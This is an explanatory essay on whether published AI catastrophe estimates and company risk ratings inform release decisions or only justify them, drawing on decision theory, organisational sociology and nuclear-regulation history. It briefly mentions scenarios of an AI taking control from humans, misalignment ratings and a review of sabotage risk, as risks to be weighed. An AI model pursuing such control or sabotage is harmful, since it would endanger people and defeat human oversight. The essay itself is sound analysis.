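# How risk estimates about AI are used to justify decisions rather than inform them

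## What is the difference between informing a decision and justifying it?

A risk estimate, meaning a stated probability, range or rating for a harmful outcome, informs a decision when a different estimate could have led to a different choice. It justifies a decision when people cite it to defend the choice to others. The same estimate can do both, but if the choice would have been the same whatever the estimate, citing it justifies the decision without having informed it. In the debate about artificial intelligence, researchers, company heads and campaigners now cite probabilities that AI will cause a catastrophe when they argue for banning the technology, building it first, releasing a model or holding one back.

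Releasing a new model is a typical decision of this kind. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) considered the choice facing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, shortly before the launch of GPT-5. The model would be useful to many millions of customers, but there was some chance that it would take control of the world from humans and perhaps kill everyone. Nobody had a reliable figure for that chance, so Häggström tried several. A probability of 10⁻³⁰ is too small to think about, but at one in a million it is much less clear whether to launch. The question has since become more pressing inside the companies. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who saw a dangerous and widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it.

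### The estimates in circulation

The best-known AI risk estimate is the personal p(doom), which Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), defined as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Definitions and time spans vary between speakers. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) gives two recent examples. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to reach a sensible figure. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside a laboratory can use a 10% p(doom) just to express enormous uncertainty, whereas almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane.

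Expert surveys ask many people the same defined question. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel of AI experts in May and June 2026 about catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave an AI-caused catastrophe a probability of 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and 0.08% and 2% if it is slow. Forecasting projects ask similar questions of people or machines chosen for skill at prediction. Harford cites one in which AI systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

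AI developers mostly publish ratings. The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, as Häggström describes it, graded a model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas, took the worst grade as the overall one, and made permission to release the model depend on it. Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment, meaning an AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised that rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's reconstruction of the calculation behind the rating, shows expected harm split by type of misalignment and then factored into terms, most of which have a verbal grade such as "somewhat low" instead of a number.

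There are also modelled scenarios, which break a catastrophe into steps or contributing factors. *We made a map of the doom debate* describes a project led by Herrington that linked the assumptions behind a p(doom) in a network, so that raising the probability of one factor raises or lowers the final figure.

Very few of these numbers are about a single release. A p(doom) of 10% covers every company and every model over years or decades. Someone deciding whether to release one model needs a smaller quantity, the amount by which releasing it would change the probability of disaster. A person can have a p(doom) of 10% and think that one particular release adds almost nothing to it.

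### Subjective probability and expected value

Some probabilities rest on counts, as when a car insurer looks at past accidents among similar drivers. Others combine observation with theory, as when scientists estimate the risk from large asteroids using the frequency of thousands of small impacts and the physics that relates size to frequency. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, makes this distinction and argues that neither basis exists for estimating the risk of human extinction from AI. That leaves subjective probability, a number that expresses a person's degree of belief.

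A degree of belief can combine uncertainty from randomness with uncertainty from ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates the difference with a die. A person has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. Going by those faces, the person might give a star a probability of 1/3, but the true probability could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6. The person could reduce this ignorance by turning the die over, but the outcome of a roll would still be random. Lohn regards ignorance as the main source of uncertainty about AI risk.

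Decision theorists use expected value to get from a probability to a choice. An action's expected value is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Häggström calculates that if GPT-5 had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, releasing it would kill 8,000 people on average. Häggström takes this figure seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because theorists still dispute calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. The result also depends heavily on what counts as a loss. If the calculation uses 10¹⁶ possible future people instead of the present population, the same probability gives 10 billion expected deaths.

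### When an estimate can change the choice

The simplest model of an informative estimate has two actions, releasing a model and holding it. Holding yields zero. Release yields a benefit B if all goes well and a loss L if it does not, and p is the probability that it does not. The expected value of release is (1 − p)B − pL, so release pays when

p < B/(B + L).

Suppose B = 1 and L = 99, so the bad outcome is 99 times as bad as the good one is good. The cut-off is then 1%, and the expected value of release is 1 − 100p. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the same kind of rule for deploying an AI model. In its example, an unsafe release is a hundred times as bad as a delay, so the cut-off is just under 1%.

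The formula can also be used to work out the values that a cut-off implies. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that 2% is the highest extinction risk he would accept without calling for a halt to AI development. He calls this number his "Faust parameter", and Häggström discusses it under that name. In the two-action model, a cut-off of 2% means that the loss is 49 times the benefit. Somebody who thinks extinction is a million times worse than success is good needs a cut-off of about one in a million. Two people can therefore agree on p but have a disagreement about release that no estimate of p will settle.

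Now suppose the company does not know p. It thinks p is equally likely to be 0.2%, if its safeguards work, or 3%, if they have a flaw. The average is 1.6%, which is above the cut-off, so without more information the company holds and gets zero. A test that reveals the true value of p could change that decision. If p is 0.2%, the company releases and gains 0.80 on average. If p is 3%, releasing has an expected value of −2, so the company still holds and gets zero. Since the two results are equally likely, the test is worth 0.40 before anyone runs it, or two fifths of the benefit of a successful release.

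If p is either 2% or 20%, the same test is worth nothing because the company holds in both cases. This is true even though the gap between the two values is far wider and the danger much greater.

| Possible values of p, equally likely | Choice without the test | Choice at the lower value | Choice at the higher value | Worth of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% or 3% | Hold | Release | Hold | 0.40 |
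| 2% or 20% | Hold | Hold | Hold | 0 |
| 0.01% or 0.5% | Release | Release | Release | 0 |

This quantity is the value of information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as how much a signal could reduce expected loss if the decision-maker used it optimally. It depends on where beliefs lie relative to the cut-off. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) makes the point that, for doctors deciding whether to intervene, two spreads of belief with the same average and variance can differ in value, depending on the threshold for treatment. Lohn cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a group of worried forecasters put it at 25%. Which group is right matters a great deal for a choice with a cut-off of 1%, but at a cut-off of 0.01% both groups would choose alike despite their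 250-fold disagreement.

An imperfect test is worth less, and may be worth nothing. In the earlier example, the company faces a p of either 0.2% or 3%. If the test is right 90% of the time, a reassuring result lowers p to 0.48%, the company releases, and the test is worth 0.26. If the test is right only 70% of the time, a reassuring result lowers p to just 1.04%, and the company still holds. The test is then worth nothing, even though the company has learned something about its model, because the result doesn't change the decision.

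The usefulness of a risk estimate depends as much on the available actions as on the probabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, so whether to build it is only part of the question. He rejects the picture of AI as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. His objection applies to the two-action model, as adding a third action shows. Suppose the company can add safeguards that cut p to a tenth of its original value and reduce the benefit from 1 to 0.7. If p was originally 2%, releasing with safeguards is worth about 0.50. If it was 20%, holding is still best. The test was worth nothing when the only choice was whether to release, but it is now worth about 0.25 because its result can help the company decide whether to release with safeguards.

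Häggström warns against applying a cut-off like Aaronson's to each release separately, because the risks add up. If each release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive after 35 releases.

### Three histories behind one record

Suppose a company says its cut-off is 1%, publishes a risk estimate of 0.2%, and releases its model. At least three different sequences of events could have produced that record.

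The company may have been ready to cancel the launch if its testers had reported a 3% risk. That would be instrumental use, because the estimate could have changed the decision.

Suppose every risk estimate that a competent person could defend lay between 0.01% and 0.5%, and release was the right choice at all of them. The exact figure would make no difference to the decision, but the company could show a sceptic the whole range and explain why release was right throughout it.

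The company may instead have decided to launch before anyone began the estimate. If the estimate had been 3%, it would have ordered a second one, moved the cut-off or launched anyway. The test, worth 0.40 to a company willing to act on it, would then be worth nothing.

To an outsider, a release that the evidence firmly supports looks the same as one that was never in question. In both cases the company gets a low risk estimate and launches, and it would have launched with a somewhat different estimate too. The two cases differ in how the company would have acted on a much worse estimate, which outsiders can't observe because there was no such estimate. This causes most of the difficulty in the subject. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a textbook example in which an organisation has a risk threshold of 0.25, its system scores 0.18, and the system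 is therefore acceptable for deployment. The arithmetic is the same whether or not a score of 0.30 would have stopped the deployment.

Timing sometimes helps to distinguish informing a decision from justifying it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low (METR, 2026). METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks of use could not have informed the original release, but they could well inform a decision to keep the model available or to release a similar one.

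It is no easier to tell whether a risk estimate informed or justified a decision to withhold a model. In April 2026, Anthropic chose not to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available, citing a large increase in the model's capabilities. Such a reason can lead to a decision without any estimate of the probability of disaster, so an estimate published alongside it might or might not have influenced the decision.

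### Use, accuracy and sincerity

Whether an estimate informs a decision is separate from whether it is accurate. People can base a launch decision on a badly wrong estimate, which then informs the decision for the worse. They can also receive an accurate estimate after they have all made up their minds. Harford retells a story about planners at a large mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their figures may have been accurate, but they had given little thought to whether the demand would be for mainframes or for laptops and game consoles, which was what the company needed to know.

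How an estimate is used is also separate from whether its author is sincere. Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" in the danger, but a campaigner who has wanted a ban for years can still quote his 10% to support it, and a company can quote it to appear frank about its product. Here, a justification device is an estimate used mainly to show that an organisation is competent and entitled to decide (legitimising use) or to support a position already held in a dispute (substantiating use), regardless of its accuracy or its author's intent.

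Harford notes that people make predictions for many reasons besides improving decisions. They do it as small talk, to get attention, and to build a reputation, which does not strictly require the predictions to come true. Some do it to gain influence or to survive. Harford's example is the astrologer of Louis XI of France. The king planned to execute him, but first invited him to predict his own death. The astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king. This prediction saved his life by changing the king's decision, but its accuracy had nothing to do with why the astrologer made it.

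## Why do organisations seek numbers they do not use to decide?

A company that cares only about making the right choice would pay for an estimate only if the result might change what it does. Real organisations collect far more information than this would explain. Feldman and March (1981), in *Information in organizations as signal and symbol*, described organisations whose members gather information, don't use it and then ask for more. Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations*, a blog summary of the paper, quotes their remark that people "ask for reports and do not read them". People sometimes act before the information they requested arrives.

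Some of the information organisations collect goes unused because people can take in only so much, and part of what reaches them is irrelevant to the decision. Incentives also contribute to the excess. The staff who collect information are often not the staff who use it, so they may care more about volume than relevance. Organisations also collect information to monitor activities such as sales or working hours, and most of those records matter only if something goes wrong. In a dispute, people slant the facts to suit their case and their opponents respond with more facts, until a sensible decision-maker believes few of them.

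Feldman and March's most influential explanation is that asking for information is a way to display competence. People expect competent decision-makers to reason from evidence. Outsiders can rarely check the reasoning, but they can see how much evidence somebody requested, so a thick report makes that person look competent whether or not anyone has read it. If this is right, numbers will come from people whose judgement others have to take on trust, and they may come after the decision as easily as before it.

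### Cheap insurance

Gathering information and leaving it unused can also be rational. Suppose one report in fifty reverses a decision, and saves £1 million when it does. Each report is then worth £20,000 on average before anyone reads it. An organisation that pays £5,000 per report gains £15,000 on average, even though 49 out of 50 reports change nothing. The safety test in the earlier example was also worth buying, even though half the time its result would have left the company's decision unchanged.

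Insurance explains why people read reports and then set them aside, and why they keep files in case of need. It explains less well why people request reports after an irreversible decision, unless they expect to face a similar decision again. In another version of this explanation, the insurance protects the manager instead of the organisation. Feldman and March point out that decision-makers expect critics to judge them once the outcome is known, so they try to anticipate as many outcomes as possible and gather more information than they can use. The organisation pays for the information, but much of the benefit goes to the manager, who is harder to blame.

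Internal politics can also explain why organisations seek numbers they do not use. *Ignorant Decision Making and Educated Inertia* presents a formal model in which members of an organisation disagree about policy, and their conflict can result in the organisation learning things it does not act on. In the model, this is more common when conditions are changeable and when members dislike risk. An unused estimate is therefore weak evidence that somebody wanted it only for show.

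### Procedures that stay apart from the work

If displays of competence bring rewards, organisations have reason to make them permanent. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many do. Modern societies share ideas about what a properly run organisation contains, such as a safety department or a team of economists. An organisation that adopts these features gains support and becomes more likely to survive, whether or not they improve its work. Econometric analysis is their example closest to a risk estimate. Even if nobody reads, understands or believes the analysis, it makes the organisation's plans respectable to investors and customers. If the plans fail, managers can use it to show that they decided prudently.

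These procedures often conflict with the work, or with each other. Organisations cope by decoupling, or allowing a gap between their formal procedures and what their members do. Staff sort out practical problems informally, and managers avoid measurements that would expose the gap. According to Meyer and Rowan, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates and schools play down measures of achievement. Outsiders such as trustees and government agencies often go along with this because they also find it easier to accept credentials than to inspect the work. Decoupling does not require bad faith. Meyer and Rowan call the confidence that sustains such organisations "in no way fraudulent" and think it may be the most reasonable way to get people to do their best.

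Decoupling should be strongest where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car and find it defective much more easily than they can discredit a high-school graduate. The theory therefore predicts that organisations with hard-to-judge products will publish the kinds of analysis their field expects and resist checks on whether the analysis affects their work. Meyer and Rowan supported these ideas with illustrations and left most of the testing to others. They proposed, for example, an experiment to test whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include econometric projections.

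A procedure adopted for show can also end up being used. *What Lies Behind Organizational Facades and How Organizational Facades Lie* (Abrahamson and Beaumard, 2008) describes a French industrial group's small research subsidiary in the United States. When headquarters demanded that research match the group's business needs, the engineers recycled old slides into a plan for five new departments. The plan delighted the visiting executives, and the engineers went back to their old projects. But the manager of the Chinese subsidiary visited, took the slides home and put the plan into practice. It succeeded there, where his staff had no old projects to protect. A risk procedure that one company adopts for show could likewise become a real constraint on another company, or on the same one under new managers.

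### Three functions of expert knowledge

These theories explain why organisations might want knowledge for show, but not when they will want it for show rather than for use. Christina Boswell (2008) tried to explain this in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, which distinguishes three functions of knowledge: instrumental (helping an organisation do its job better), legitimising (strengthening its claim to resources or to authority over a subject) and substantiating (supporting a position it already holds).

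Boswell assumes that organisations mainly want legitimacy, which means meeting society's expectations about how they should be structured, what they should say and what they should do. They seek it hardest when their survival is uncertain or when rivals threaten their resources. How they seek it depends on how others judge them. Boswell uses Brunsson's distinction between action organisations, which others judge by results, and political organisations, which others judge by their statements and decisions. In earlier work, Brunsson (1986) had described talk, decisions and products as separate outputs that may contradict one another.

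An action organisation is likely to use research instrumentally if it recognises that gaps in its knowledge are harming its results. A political organisation gains legitimacy by expressing the right values and visibly responding to problems that people want it to address. If the people around it respect expertise, it gains from a commitment to research even when the research does not change its policies. These are ideal types, and a real organisation may have features of both.

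Both types may use knowledge to substantiate a position, and whether they do depends mainly on the policy. People have to disagree about it, since an organisation without opponents has little need for extra support. The opponents also have to accept that evidence and analysis should settle the dispute, which Boswell calls a technocratic mode of settlement. If they think popular support should settle it, usually because they disagree about values or interests, an expert study will help either side less.

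| Condition | Instrumental | Legitimising | Substantiating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation's position | Insecure | Insecure | Insecure |
| What others judge it by | Results | Statements and decisions | Either |
| Policy | No condition | No condition | Contested |
| What people must accept | The organisation sees gaps in its own knowledge | People working on the policy see gaps in knowledge | Opponents agree that evidence should settle the dispute |

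An insecure organisation facing real uncertainty could meet the conditions for all three functions at once, so we cannot tell from its insecurity which function the research serves. Boswell therefore also lists observable indicators, such as how closely decision-makers follow the research. The theory also predicts that publication will differ by function. An organisation seeking legitimacy will publicise its use of research widely, especially when others question its role. One defending a position will publish selectively, when a decision on that position is near. One that wants knowledge only to improve its results has no particular reason to publish.

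### The European Migration Network

Boswell applied the theory to the European Commission's directorate for justice, liberty and security, which set up the European Migration Network in 2002. The network's stated purpose was instrumental, to supply research and data on immigration and asylum that would improve European policy. Boswell conducted nine interviews, collected questionnaires from ten of the directorate's officials, observed three of the network's meetings and read its documents.

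At first the directorate had little idea what it wanted to learn. The European Council had called for a network, and officials were under pressure to produce one. They gave it a very broad remit and wanted independent, reputable researchers to staff it, which Boswell interprets as a concern with scientific credentials. The arrangement did not last. Interior ministries wanted to choose their own representatives, usually government officials, and the Commission came to doubt that independent experts could keep the subject out of politics. One senior official called the original hope of an objective view of migration "utter nonsense", because one side or the other would always use the findings politically.

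The network's first major study, on how immigration affects European societies, was so controversial that the Commission cancelled its planned launch. Later studies were narrower and more closely tied to upcoming decisions, but some came too late. The study of asylum reception appeared in May 2006, when the relevant directive was already in force. Another, on voluntary return, was due several months after ministers had discussed the issue. Few officials outside the network's staff knew about its studies, and the officials drafting policy got their information elsewhere.

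The people who ran the network insisted that it contributed to policy. Senior officials were more interested in studies that supported the Commission's preferences or got governments used to discussing sensitive subjects, such as migrants in the health sector. Boswell concluded that the network had mainly served to provide legitimacy, although from about 2004 officials put more emphasis on its usefulness to policy and saw how it could help substantiate their positions.

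She chose this case because it favoured the theory. The directorate was insecure, remote from the effects of its policies and active in a contested field, and she acknowledges that these features "stack the probabilities in favour of symbolic knowledge utilization". Her study shows that an organisation can run a research programme its own policy staff barely use, but not how common this is. The late reports don't prove much by themselves, because poor coordination can delay a study that people sincerely want to use.

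### Why the display is so often a number

An organisation could also look competent by citing a respected expert's opinion, so legitimacy alone does not explain the demand for calculations. Theodore Porter, a historian of science, argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) and again in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996) that experts calculate by fixed rules when outsiders distrust them. A strong profession can rely on its members' judgement, but a weak one has to give up some of that freedom to gain credibility. In the 1920s and 1930s, for example, leading American accountants argued that figures were often misleading without professional interpretation, but regulators wanted standard categories and largely prevailed.

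Porter's main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built flood defences and waterways. According to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, outsiders in the early twentieth century usually accepted the Corps' numbers on its authority, so it had little need for standard methods. The Flood Control Act of 1936 then required the Corps to find that a project's benefits exceeded its costs before Congress could authorise it. The requirement changed little at first, because the members of Congress who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and did not look closely at its calculations.

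The pressure came from electricity companies, which objected to power from public dams, and from railways, which objected to canals. Both sent representatives to congressional hearings, where they made the Corps explain its sampling methods, freight forecasts and assumptions about interest rates. They won few of these disputes, but they made it very hard for the Corps to defend decisions by appealing to its own judgement.

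Conflict between government agencies did even more to change the methods. On the Kings River in California, the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build the same large dam. A presidential directive gave the project to whichever agency's purpose, flood control or irrigation, accounted for more of the benefits. The agencies used different methods and got contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight went on for more than a decade. To avoid another such fight, officials tried to make the methods uniform and increasingly hired academic economists to apply them. Porter describes the economists' influence as "grounded in a presumption of impotence". Officials allowed the economists close to important decisions because they assumed the economists were only following rules.

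Distrust may not be the whole explanation. The National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) notes that in the decade before the Act the Corps was already using some benefit and cost figures to discipline its growing programmes, which sounds more like using numbers to decide. Porter's history also shows that a number used as a defence can still have value, because the Corps' critics forced it to reveal assumptions it could otherwise have kept to itself.

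Porter's theory predicts that experts will produce numbers when they cannot simply ask for trust, and will make their methods more explicit when a capable opponent attacks them. Experts whom nobody challenges will publish less. Consistent with this, *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, contrasts British regulators, who traditionally relied on informal, private understandings, with the American system, which was open, quantitative and adversarial.

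### Impossible plans and protection from blame

Unlike the Corps, which could measure floods and freight, some organisations have to show that they can handle disasters they have almost no experience of. The sociologist Lee Clarke calls the resulting plans "fantasy documents", because organisations promise more in them than anyone can deliver and use them to persuade audiences that dangerous systems are safe. He came up with the term while studying the response to the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska.

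*Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* (University of Chicago Press) gives the figures from the Alaskan oil industry's plans. Out of 4,000 barrels of spilled oil, 400 would evaporate or weather away, skimmers would collect 1,000 and another 1,000 would disperse. The remaining 1,600 would reach the shore, where crews would recover 1,500. That would leave 100 barrels, or 2.5%, for nature to disperse. Clarke says that no response to a spill on open water had ever recovered as much as 20%. The planners had applied assumptions that worked for small spills in sheltered water to large ones, and government officials had approved the result. Clarke reported from Alaska that some of the aircraft and chemical dispersants were as far away as Arizona during the actual emergency.

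In a review of Clarke's book *Mission Improbable*, Guillén (2001) explains that such plans grow out of conflicts among companies, regulators, courts, protesters and the press, and need not come from a scheming management. The plans turn an unmeasurable uncertainty into a risk that people can accept. Guillén's main criticism is that Clarke never settles whether the plans do harm, as Guillén suspects, or make no difference. Clarke sometimes suggests that organisations carry on as before, and sometimes that the plans make them less vigilant.

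Clarke's account predicts that organisations that run dangerous systems, and need others to tolerate those systems, will give confident figures when they seek approval. The figures may be very precise even where the organisations have little experience. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, extends the prediction to the aftermath of a disaster, when officials write "lessons learned" reports to prove that somebody has done something.

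In *The Risk Management of Everything*, Michael Power (2004) emphasises blame. He distinguishes primary risk, the danger an organisation is meant to control, from secondary risk, the danger to the organisation itself if something goes wrong. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are materially wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor will lose money or reputation as a result. Power argues that professionals and organisations increasingly devote themselves to secondary risk. Each acts rationally, so none has a reason to stop alone, but the public gets less honest judgement. His example is university references for students, which have become so bland that employers hire consultants to find out what they want to know.

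Power predicted that auditors' reports would settle into standard forms with "defensive, uninformative wording". His argument also implies that organisations will publish more about risk after scandals and new rules, and that much of what they publish will describe their procedures. His evidence is a set of examples from a lecture, so it supports the mechanism he describes better than it supports his claim that the problem is growing.

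Porter and Power seem to disagree about what a threatened expert will publish. Porter expects explicit numbers, while Power expects cautious wording. Which one the expert chooses may depend on whether an accepted method exists. An expert who followed such a method can blame it for a wrong number. Without one, a precise probability is a personal judgement that critics can later hold against the expert, so a vague rating is safer.

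### Hypotheses about AI

None of these theories was about AI, so their predictions about it are untested. An AI company looks like an action organisation in most of its business. Customers notice if a model is slow or makes mistakes, so the company has good reason to use measurements of speed and accuracy to improve it. But customers cannot see whether a release raised the probability of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.2%. Outsiders have to judge how the company handles that risk largely by its statements and decisions, as they would judge a political organisation. Boswell's theory therefore predicts that the company will use catastrophe estimates mainly to gain legitimacy, and will publicise them most when governments or the public question its right to develop AI.

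Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts that AI companies will adopt similar safety documents while their internal practices continue to differ. Clarke's predicts that companies will write confident plans for controlling systems that nobody has yet had to control, using assumptions taken from more familiar failures. If Porter is right, companies will explain their methods more fully after rivals or critics attack them. Because there is no accepted way to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, Porter's and Power's theories together predict that companies will publish ratings and descriptions of procedure more often than probabilities. AI developers do mostly publish ratings, but this was already known, so it cannot count as a successful prediction.

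The government institutes that test AI models resemble Boswell's directorate if they are new, depend on others for their powers and cannot block a release. Such an institute is likely to publicise its expertise widely, especially when its budget or remit is in doubt. An institute that can require developers to fix what it finds has results of its own to improve, so it is likely to care more about getting its findings to developers in time than about publicity.

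Campaign groups have little direct control over AI, so others judge them largely by what they say. They are likely to cite estimates that support the policy they already want. Groups that favour a ban are likely to choose high probabilities of catastrophe, and groups that favour rapid development are likely to choose low ones or attack the high ones as unscientific. Boswell's conditions also imply that both kinds of group will cite fewer numbers when the argument turns to questions of value, such as whether a company may impose any risk of extinction on people who have not consented to it.

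If the insurance account is right, a company wants estimates in case they change its mind, so it has no need to publish them. It should spend the most on them when a release is a close call, and stop once the decision is irreversible and no similar one lies ahead. Evidence of expensive, unpublished estimates with this timing would count against the theories of display, even if most of the estimates changed no decisions.

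## What did nuclear regulators do with accident probabilities?

In the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) fitted Boswell's description of an insecure organisation. It both promoted and regulated nuclear power, opponents accused it of neglecting safety, and members of Congress wanted to break it up. The AEC paid for a calculation of the probability of a reactor accident, largely hoping to convince the public that reactors were safe. Public support for nuclear power fell anyway, but engineers learned from the calculation which failures were most likely to melt a reactor's core.

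### WASH-740 and its unpublished update

The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) trouble began with an estimate of how bad a nuclear accident could be. Congress wanted the estimate in 1957, while it was preparing a law on compensation for such accidents. The AEC produced *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740. Its main finding, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), was that an accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage if a reactor lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed.

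The AEC relied on a poll of experts, who put the probability of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year. It conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. One in a million had already been used as a target. In 1950, a safety committee worried about explosions at the government's Hanford reactors had said that proof of such a low probability would dispel its concerns. General Electric, which ran the reactors, had too little operating experience and computing power to provide that proof.

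Opponents of nuclear power quoted WASH-740 so often that a later AEC chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, called it an "albatross around our necks". In 1964, the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC asked for an update, which produced higher estimates because reactors had grown. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the new figures as 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of damage.

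The AEC hoped that a low probability would put these consequences in context, and it obtained two estimates. A contractor used the short operating record and could conclude only that a reactor would have a major accident at most once every 500 years. At that rate, a country with 1,000 reactors could have two major accidents a year. The other estimate combined judgement with failure data and put the probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per year of reactor operation. The AEC's regulatory staff thought the estimates were useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

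### Fake probabilities

For a while the AEC did not need a probability, because it argued that the containment building would hold in any accident. In 1966, its advisers realised that the molten core of a large reactor might break through the containment. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later recalled that the industry could no longer call the damage described in WASH-740 impossible and had to argue instead that such an accident was extremely unlikely.

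Companies were willing to give regulators accident probabilities. In 1969, E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, warned that reactors might fail to shut down after a routine disturbance, such as a loss of the water supply to the boilers. A typical plant had such a disturbance every year, and Epler estimated that the shutdown system would fail about once in a thousand attempts, so 1,000 reactors would have about one failure a year. General Electric put the odds of such a failure at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called this "nonsense" and told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". Experts in three countries put the odds between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

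The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) left the most severe accidents out of its environmental impact statements because it judged their probability to be one in 100 million, too low to be credible. It had not calculated this figure, and the new Environmental Protection Agency pressed the AEC to back it up. The AEC's staff also adopted an informal goal of one in a million for all major accidents and one in ten million for any single type. Checking whether a reactor met these goals would have taken generations of operating experience.

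### How a fault tree works

Despite the lack of experience, regulators could use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the probability of an accident from the probabilities of the failures that could lead to it. One of its main tools is the fault tree, which Bell Labs developed in 1962 for American ballistic missiles and some researchers now apply to AI. To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with an unwanted event, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works backwards through the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes that could cause it.

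Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the core alone, and each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together 1/100 × 1/100 of the time, or one time in 10,000. Multiplying probabilities this way lets engineers claim far more reliability than they could demonstrate by testing. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, points out that a single part would have to run for more than 114,000 years to complete a billion hours of operation, a common requirement for critical equipment.

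But the two pumps may share a weakness. A fire could cut the power to both, or the factory could have made the same mistake in each. Suppose 5% of each pump's failures have a shared cause that disables both. The probability of a shared failure is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. The probability that both pumps fail from separate causes is 0.0095 × 0.0095, or about 0.00009. The total is about 0.00059, or 1 in 1,700, which is about six times the figure for independent pumps.

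Engineers call this common-cause failure, and it limits how much spare equipment can reduce risk. If the pumps were independent, adding a third would cut the probability of losing them all from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. If 5% of failures are shared, a third pump cuts it only from 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 2,000. An estimate as small as General Electric's can come from multiplying many probabilities as if the failures were independent. Seven independent safeguards that each failed one time in 100 would all fail together one time in 100 trillion. Epler's estimate allowed for common causes. A shared defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

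To work out how often pump failures would lead to an accident, the analyst uses an event tree, which starts with a fault and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and both pumps then fail 1 time in 1,700, this sequence melts the core once in 1.7 million years. The analyst repeats the calculation for every sequence and adds up the results. The total will be too low if the analyst leaves out a sequence and too high if the failure rates are pessimistic.

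### Why the AEC wanted the study

In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked for the unpublished update of WASH-740. The AEC refused but promised a completely new version. In March 1972, Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineering professor at MIT, to discuss a study that would estimate the probabilities and consequences of accidents. Hanauer wanted the study but wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Rasmussen warned him that the result would lack precision.

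People at the AEC wanted different things from the study. Wellock cites a notebook in which Tom Murley, a staff member, recorded the general manager's hope that the report would "bury WASH-740". Saul Levine, who ran the study day to day, thought the method could help regulators with difficult problems such as Epler's shutdown failures. Commissioner James Ramey, a passionate supporter of nuclear power, remembered the failed update and wanted Rasmussen to have convincing probabilities before he studied consequences. In January 1973, Ramey quipped that he was against the study if it showed "just one human life" lost.

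A lawyer for anti-nuclear groups then threatened to sue for the old update, and the AEC decided it had to release the document. Newspapers were about to get an estimate of 45,000 deaths, which made a new study more attractive. At the end of May 1973, Rasmussen told the commissioners that he roughly estimated the probability of a core melt with serious health consequences at one in a million. He estimated that the worst case would cause 1,400 early deaths and happen once in 10 billion years. Ramey relented, and Murley wrote in his notebook, "OK to go ahead!"

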